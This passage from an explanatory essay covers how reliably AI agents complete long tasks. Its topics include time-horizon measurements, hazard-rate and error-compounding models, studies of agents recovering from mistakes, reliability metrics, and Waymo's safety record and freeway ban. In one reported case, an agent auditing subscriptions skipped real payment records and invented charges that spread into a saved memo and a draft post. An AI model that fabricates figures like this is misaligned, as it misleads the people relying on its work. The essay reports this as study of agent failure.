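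This is a serious problem for any comparison at 80%. It matters much less at 50%, where the same 15% would cut the horizon only from 40 hours to 28. The rough 50% horizon from OpenAI's October figures is about 2.2 hours, or about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of Naam's gap, but a large difference remains. It would help to know how often OpenAI's researchers finish the same assignments themselves.

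Naam is right that METR's horizon is a bad estimate of how much work an agent can take over, and METR says much the same in its own explanations. His argument about the rate of progress is weaker, because his evidence of slow growth is measured at an 80% success rate, where impossible tasks and harder assignments can hide much of an improvement. It is also hard to describe progress as slow when OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

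### A time horizon for chess

Epoch AI raised a different doubt in 2025, citing a calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu of what METR's method would have shown if its tasks had come from chess. People generally play better when they have longer to think, so a program's strength can be expressed as the thinking time a person would need to match it. By this measure, computers had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, and today's programs would have horizons of decades. The conversion from playing strength to time is speculative, particularly at the upper end, since nobody has spent decades on a game of chess. Still, a forecaster in 1992 who took the chess result as a general measure of machine ability would have wrongly expected computers to take over a great deal of ordinary work.

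Language models show the same contrast between tasks. Epoch AI noted that in 2025 people scored about 73% on a set of simple computer tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best systems scored just over 40%. Those systems could also find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. Their horizon was therefore under two minutes for the computer tasks but days for finding facts in long texts.

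METR has since measured horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points. This is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to software. The model that repairs a program can also draft a contract or analyse a survey, whereas a chess computer could only play chess. The week-long horizon is therefore better evidence of what machines can do in general than a chess horizon was in 1992. But METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so we can't assume the week-long horizon holds for other work without testing the agent there.

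## Why does success fall as tasks grow longer?

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step fails the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. An improvement that would barely show in a test of single steps therefore takes the agent from usually failing the 100-step task to usually completing it.

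Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to find the longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Here *p* is the accuracy per step, *s* the required success rate and *H* the number of steps. For a 50% success rate, an agent that is right on 99% of steps can manage about 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.5% can manage about 138. This half-point gain, which looks negligible on a test of single steps, doubles the length of task the agent can complete.

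The formula assumes that each step carries the same risk whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. Real agents break the second assumption whenever they notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The first assumption also fails, because errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads its instructions, for example, may get the next forty steps wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors than the formula predicts.

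### A half-life for agents

METR measures tasks in hours of human work, not in steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an equivalent rule for hours. He assumed a constant **hazard rate**, which means that the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, never changes. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

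*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

*S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *T* is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. If *T* is eight hours, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 80% horizon is about 2.6 hours, its 90% horizon about 73 minutes and its 99% horizon about 7 minutes.

Ord attributed the decline to long tasks being chains of smaller ones, all of which the agent has to complete. His curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. For the best model in the data it was about a quarter as long, which he thought close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence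 that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also pointed out that the human results pool people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected anything.

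### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. With *T* again as the 50% horizon, it is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)ᵏ)

The extra number *k* is called the shape. If *k* is 1, the curve is Ord's half-life curve. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

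These results changed Ord's mind. In February he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard, because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but the shape had changed little, so their hazard seemed to decline in much the same way as that of older models.

The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long tasks. The table applies each formula to an agent or person with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The last row uses METR's curve, with its steepness *b* set to 1.

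| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 (many agents) | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.37 (people) | 22 minutes | a third of a second | 31% |
| METR's curve, *b* = 1 | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 20% |

Hamilton's Weibull curves fit the data about as well as METR's curve, but Ord reports that they give a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

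The figure for people is hard to believe as a description of any one person. Taken literally, it implies that someone who succeeds half the time at tasks that take a day would fail one in a hundred tasks that take a third of a second. This result comes partly from extrapolating the formula far beyond the data, but it is also a reason to suspect that a low *k* reflects something other than how one person's risk of failure changes during a task.

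### Easy and hard tasks in the same pile

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall over time even when it doesn't fall within any single task. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 long tasks. Half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 1.0 per hour.

| Hours into the task | Easy tasks not yet failed | Hard tasks not yet failed | Average hazard per hour |
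|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 452 | 184 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 409 | 68 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 370 | 25 | 0.16 |

After three hours the average hazard has dropped from 0.55 to about 0.16, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake this drop for the agent becoming more reliable as it worked. Demographers see the same effect in death rates, because the frailest members of a group tend to die first.

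Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects time-horizon data in general. Whenever the steepness of METR's curve is 1 or less, exactly the same curve could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from a mixture in which every task gets riskier as it goes on. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty between tasks, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 typical of real agents.

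Hamilton's estimates therefore don't show that the risk declines within a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, before the Weibull results changed his mind. The footnote now looks more accurate than his later view.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in this way. If every task near an agent's 50% horizon had an even chance of success, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Much of the decline in success with length must therefore come from tasks that a particular agent reliably can't do, rather than from slips that could happen on any task.

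### What repeated runs can settle

Repeated runs of the same task help separate differences between tasks from changes during a task. In the example above, the agent completes about 40% of three-hour tasks in a single run. If all the tasks were equally hard, it would succeed twice in a row on 16% of them. The actual figure is 28%, because an agent that has succeeded once was probably working on an easy task.

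With a constant hazard, the 28% is also the chance that a single run completes a six-hour task drawn from the same mixture, because surviving three hours twice is as hard as surviving six hours once. If the hazard rose within each task, six hours in one run would be harder, so the single task with a 28% success rate would be shorter than six hours; if the hazard fell, it would be longer. Zhao uses this comparison to estimate whether the hazard rises or falls. It works for any mix of task difficulty, provided that the mix is the same at every length.

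When Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data, all five leading models seemed to have a rising hazard. In the newer data, Zhao compared runs launched at different times, to guard against shared faults that make runs agree. This was possible for five models, and three of them also seemed to have a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models. The idea of a falling hazard has therefore lost its main support, but the evidence for a rising hazard depends on which tasks are included.

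### The same steps inside a longer task

Ord's and Hamilton's readings also require the first hour of a ten-hour task to be as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't show whether it is, because each task has only one length and METR records only whether the agent finished it.

Zhao tested the assumption on chains of arithmetic. In each step, the model multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was given 100 chains in two versions, one with 24 steps and one with the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. It attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did about 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96.

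Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop in success, even though they added only 144 tokens on Qwen3-8B. Asking for more steps from the same lists made little difference on Qwen3-8B but a clear one on gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate fell to about that of a short task.

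Splitting a long job into short ones can therefore help, but only if someone or something can check that the halfway result is right. A wrong value passed on at step 24 would spoil everything after it.

These were two small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for a leading agent repairing software. The test would be easy to repeat on realistic work. An evaluator could give an agent a one-day project and a one-week project that have the same first day, and record whether its work was still correct at the end of that day in each.

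### Carrying out a plan

An agent can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do, or because it makes a mistake while doing it. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second kind of failure with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

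Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the main group had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Their accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, whereas people usually improve with practice.

To find out why, the researchers filled the earlier turns of the conversation with correct answers, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. All the models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call **self-conditioning**. It probably comes from training on next-word prediction, since another wrong answer is a likely continuation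 of a series of wrong ones. Length had almost no effect on the accuracy of very large models, but their own errors still reduced it.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason this way were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of mistakes as after a clean one. Reasoning also let models handle far more steps within a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 erred on about one step in 10,000 and Gemini on about one in 540, so both would look nearly perfect on a short test.

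A later experiment suggests that reasoning doesn't fully protect models from the effect of earlier mistakes in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for most of the open models. The small gpt-oss-20b fell from 52% to 18% on one set after seeing a single wrong solution. Telling models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy, and their new attempts at a number puzzle still resembled the wrong solution in structure.

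The stronger models were much less affected. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88% on the same set and from 88% to 82% on another. Cheng's models had to study the mistakes, whereas the Qwen3 models in the running-total task didn't look back at their earlier answers. An agent that debugs its own program has to study its mistakes too, so Cheng's experiment is probably closer to real work.

### How often do agents repair their own mistakes?

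*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and office software. The agents fixed 725 of them, or about half, without help. A typical repair took two or three steps, though one took 78. On desktop tasks, the newer of two Claude models fixed 66% of its errors, and the older one fixed 46%.

Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error and 21% of those on which they repaired none. Some of this difference must arise because both repair and success are more likely on easier tasks. Agents also sometimes succeed without repairing their errors, contrary to the simple formula.

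Errors that agents don't fix quickly are much harder to correct. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, collected 619 failed runs on long computer tasks and found the decisive mistake in each. They then restored the computer to its state at a chosen point after the mistake and let the same model continue. GPT 5.5 recovered in 22% of these trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 24%. These rates are lower than Duan's partly because Hu and colleagues used only failed runs, which leaves out every mistake the agent had already fixed.

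Most of the decisive mistakes didn't produce an error message. The agent misread a screen, followed a bad plan or stopped too early, and everything still looked plausible. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented charges instead. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting the post would have left the memo wrong and the real charges missing.

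Agents noticed that something was wrong in only 20 to 38% of the trials. Warning them that there had been a mistake helped somewhat. Telling them its location helped far more, raising one model's recovery rate by 20 percentage points. Even then, the best models failed in more than half of their trials.

Models recovered less often when they took over later. Opus 4.8 recovered 29% of the time when it took over immediately after the mistake and 18% of the time after 20 steps. After 25 steps, no model recovered. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by then they could no longer see the one that showed the mistake. There were few trials with the best models at 25 steps, and a system with better records might recover more often. But a longer task gives a hidden mistake more time to spread, and an agent with a short record may no longer be able to find where it began.

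### Why a clean history can mislead

An agent's old errors can cause new ones. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing errors from the history helps, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models took over tasks such as filling in a weekly plan after an earlier agent had entered a wrong value.

After a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful information. In another version, the history falsely showed the earlier agent entering the correct value, while the plan still contained the wrong one. The models then got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. The false history contained the right answer, but it gave the models less reason to change the plan.

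In the running-total experiment, correcting the record removed the mistake because the mistake existed only there. An agent at work also changes files, databases and other people's calendars, where the effects of a mistake can remain after the record is corrected. If the agent's history is shortened to save space, the summary needs to include any mistake whose effects remain.

### Can developers train agents to recover?

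Training an agent on successful runs doesn't seem to teach it to repair its mistakes. Hu and colleagues further trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on tasks completed without serious mistakes. Its success rate from a fresh start rose from 9% to 14%, but it still recovered from only 0.35% of its own failures. When they trained it instead on examples of agents tracing and repairing errors, its recovery rate rose by about ten percentage points and its success rate from a fresh start reached about 25%, but it still couldn't repair mistakes made 20 or more steps earlier.

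The larger gain from training on repair suggests that the model failed at long tasks partly because it recovered poorly from mistakes. An agent may still be unable to fix some mistakes, however well it checks its work. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* examined models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that repeatedly revised their own programs, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

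Software around the agent can make some mistakes easier to repair. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly saves both the agent's history and the state of its working environment. After a mistake, the agent can return to an earlier point with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments, where the system could restore the files to their earlier state. It couldn't undo actions that had already affected people outside that environment, such as emailing the wrong figures to a client.

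## How dependable must a system be before it can act alone?

If an agent puts wrong figures into one email in ten, a colleague who reads every draft will be annoyed but may still find it useful, while a company that lets it send the emails unread will soon have angry clients. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's reliability requirements should rise with its autonomy. They think coding assistants could spread so widely despite their mistakes because a programmer normally reviews the code before it takes effect.

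The paper borrows from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as separate from average performance. It measures consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at a set of ten tasks. Agent A always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task. Once a manager knows which two tasks A fails, a person can do those and A can do the rest alone. This doesn't work with B, because any of its attempts might fail.

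Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a score for outcome consistency:

*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed. A task scores 1 if its attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. Agent A therefore has a consistency of 1, and Agent B has (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so a high score is useful only alongside a good success rate. The score overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents when there are few attempts. With five attempts per task, Agent B would score about 0.49 on average, because it would complete a third of the tasks on all five attempts by luck.

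Many researchers instead report the chance that an agent completes the same task *k* times in a row, written pass^*k*. For five attempts, this is 80% for Agent A and 33% for Agent B. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks on one attempt but only 25% eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, the eight-attempt figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o was somewhere between A and B.

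Two successful attempts can also differ in ways that matter to an employer. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next is difficult to budget for, and one that takes its steps in a different order each time is harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues score both kinds of variation, but accept that variety is welcome in a brainstorming tool.

### Reworded requests and misplaced confidence

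**Robustness** is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of requests as written and 60% of them when they are reworded, its robustness to wording is 0.75. Other tests make the agent's tools fail at random or change the date format in a database.

**Predictability** concerns whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose two agents review software and are each right 70% of the time. One reports 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but nobody can use that confidence to decide which answers to check. The other reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration is worse, yet its owner could accept the confident answers and send the rest to a person.

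The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate good answers from bad ones. In the version used here, it is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79, and the other agent scores 0.97.

**Severity** matters because two agents with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of damage. One may put files in the wrong folder while the other deletes them from a shared drive. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a score by multiplying the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Minor violations count as 0.25 and serious ones as 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule on 2% of tasks and a serious one on another 2% would score 0.975, despite doing serious harm on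 one task in fifty. They leave this score out of their overall average because it can be high even when an agent does serious harm that often.

### Have agents become more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service requests. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Each model attempted every task five times. It also received five rewordings of each request and worked with tools that failed a fifth of the time.

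Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline requests and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Models handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to changes in wording. Newer models were better calibrated and broke far fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task.

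Khanal and colleagues measured how reliability changes with task length. They made 23,392 attempts with ten open models on 396 tasks that take humans from under five minutes to over two hours. On software tasks, the average share of the work completed fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so how much errors compound depends heavily on the type of work. Giving the agents a simple memory of earlier steps didn't improve any model's results on long tasks.

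Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. The newest in the first were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the second used no closed models. Later tests suggest that consistency has improved a good deal, at least on structured work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of attempts, with an estimated 12% chance of completing a task 20 times in a row. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 58% and 47%, a much larger gain in consistency than in average success.

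*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found something similar when 19 models carried out long sequences of software requests. Given five attempts at each task, even the weakest model completed 85% of the tasks at least once. The share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%, so the models differed mainly in consistency. The leading models' five-out-of-five rates were 2 to 4 points below their average success rates, while one small model's was 26 points below.

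Agents look less dependable on harder engineering work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), agents worked on unfamiliar software projects. Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 47 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 9 of them every time. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 36 at least once and 15 every time. Opus would be more useful to someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, but Astra would be safer for work that nobody checks.

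Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that capable models will become reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%, and that current models are far from it. The objection has since gained some support. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents looked for the causes of faults in computer systems. Moving from a weaker model to a stronger one raised the share of faults solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it cut the share solved on some attempts and missed on others from about a third to 7 or 8%. Capability and consistency can therefore improve together, but an employer would still have to measure both, since Opus and Astra rank differently on each.

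Agents haven't improved as steadily at identifying when they need help. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), agents succeeded on 93% of their attempts but reported an average confidence of 32%. If a company required human review whenever an agent was less than 80% confident, most of the work its staff reviewed would be correct.

### How many trials does it take?

A test with no failures doesn't show that failures are impossible. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

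(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the **rule of three** gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 would take about 470 trials.

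Repeating a small set of tasks provides less evidence of an agent's dependability than the number of attempts suggests. If some kinds of request always defeat an agent, five attempts at the same task amount to only one trial. An agent that passed all 26 airline tasks five times each could then still fail on as many as 11% of new requests, whereas treating its 130 successes as independent would put the failure rate below 2.3%.

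Safety engineers often need much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this through test flights alone, a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years without such a failure. At the strictest of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, a standard for industrial equipment, an emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as 1 in 100,000, which is the lowest failure rate in the standard's range for that level.

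Engineers achieve very low failure rates largely through design and analysis. They use components whose failure rates they know and add independent backups. If two shutdown systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, and no single fault can disable both, they fail together once in 100 million. It is hard to do the same with language models. A second copy of the model could check an agent's work, but if it misreads an ambiguous instruction in the same way, it will approve the mistake. A checker that misses half the errors only halves the failure rate.

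Reliability engineering requires a definition of failure, the demands on the system and the conditions in which it will operate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that all of these are unsettled for AI agents, which may encounter any web page or instruction. A driverless taxi is easier to judge because its operator can count crashes and miles and decide where it goes.

### From demonstration to service

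In 1995 Navlab 5, a minivan that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had fitted with a camera and a computer, steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The researchers worked the accelerator and brake. The remaining 2% came to more than 50 miles, so the van still needed someone at the wheel. Ten years later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course with nobody on board, in a race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

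Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It took 25 years to get from steering 98% of the way in 1995 to a public service in one city.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of different rare situations. Suppose one of them, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, comes up once in a million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 80 years. But if there are a thousand such situations, a car will meet one of them every thousand miles on average. Human drivers can usually work out what to do the first time they meet one. Waymo's engineers had to collect or simulate such cases and test whether the software handled them.

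Waymo also made the problem smaller by limiting where its cars drive. The industry calls this Level 4 automation, in which the car needs no human supervision under certain conditions. At Level 2, which many ordinary cars now have, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. A Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions, but IIHS notes that none exists. Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 US cities by November 2026, and that it enters new cities by running trials on closed courses before phased tests on public roads.

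When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can request help from a remote employee, who can look through its cameras and answer a question or suggest a path. The car's software still decides how the car moves. This lets Waymo run a service without solving every rare situation in advance, provided that the car can detect when it needs help and wait safely for an answer.

Remote assistance works less well when many cars need it at once. If a city had 1,000 cars and each needed a minute of help every two hours, about eight employees would be busy at any time. If a power cut put out the traffic lights and every car needed a minute of help every five minutes, 200 employees would be busy. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut led to a surge of requests. Waymo said that its cars had successfully crossed thousands of junctions where the lights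 were out, but that some had added to the congestion because of delays in answering their requests.

### Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
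|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

By these figures, people driving the same distance would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be nearly three times the observed rate, which would still be about 85% below the human benchmark. Showing that a fleet is much safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles than showing that it is slightly safer.

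Deaths alone are harder to assess. Slightly more than one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so its table doesn't show how its death rate compares.

The IIHS study provides a check on Waymo's safety that is independent of the company, although it covers only about 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

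These results are less favourable than Waymo's own claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, partly because the IIHS city figures include crashes without injuries and end in 2024. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for injury crashes that people never report, and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Both adjustments are sensible, but they raise the human crash rate, so the size of Waymo's lead depends partly on how accurate they are.

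Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes, and the IIHS researchers agreed. They judged that only 22% of the 736 relevant crash reports from driverless-car companies described something a person would probably have reported to the police. Companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said that the cars were safer "on a limited scale" but that the data wouldn't allow continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

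Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful driver might be safer than average, so taking a Waymo might be a worse choice for them than the table implies. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the safety of the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. This is a fair reply for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but the average driver is a less useful comparison for a sober parent deciding how to get the children to school.

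News reports can also make a system seem less dependable than it is. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that crashes per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

Driving has a much looser standard than aviation. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the human benchmark is about one crash with a serious injury or death every 190,000 hours, which is thousands of times more frequent than the catastrophic failures aviation allows. Waymo's rate would still be a few hundred times too high for aviation, though an aviation catastrophe usually kills many more people. Waymo could enter service with far less reliability than an aircraft because the human drivers it competes with are also far less reliable.

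### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, where its cars have had trouble with roadworks. In May 2026 the company paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars responded to construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes some of them driving past signs marking a ramp as closed.

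California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, after three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that the construction-zone incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, but it also took its cars off freeways in every other market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

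At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in two actions. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says one recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas if one person misreads a row of traffic cones, the next driver may well read it correctly. This may be why three cars with the same software drove into one construction zone. A fleet's miles are therefore not fully independent trials, and millions of uneventful miles on city streets are weak evidence of how the cars will handle a closed freeway lane at night. But engineers can correct every car at once, if the correction works.

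To regain permission to drive on freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Its crash record can't provide that evidence, because the incidents that led to the ban involved no crashes. The company may still carry passengers without a driver on California's surface streets.

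## What happens when an agent runs for days or months?

An agent running a shop has to keep track of what it ordered last week, which supplier overcharged it and what it promised a customer on Monday, whereas a Waymo car can drive today without any record of yesterday's passengers. Few decisions in a year of shopkeeping would take a person more than an hour, but the decisions have to stay consistent with one another over months.

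*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks. It criticizes researchers for confusing three things, namely how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. A model that can take in several novels at once may still have no record of the previous day's session.

### Working beyond the context window

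A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so any information specific to a particular job has to be in the text it receives. The **context window** is the most text it can take in at once, often about a million tokens in recent models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending machine for a simulated year and generate 60 to 100 million tokens each. A million-token window would hold less than 2% of that, so the scaffold has to select the text the model receives next.

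| Method | What the model sees later | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep recent text | The last stretch of the history | Older events disappear |
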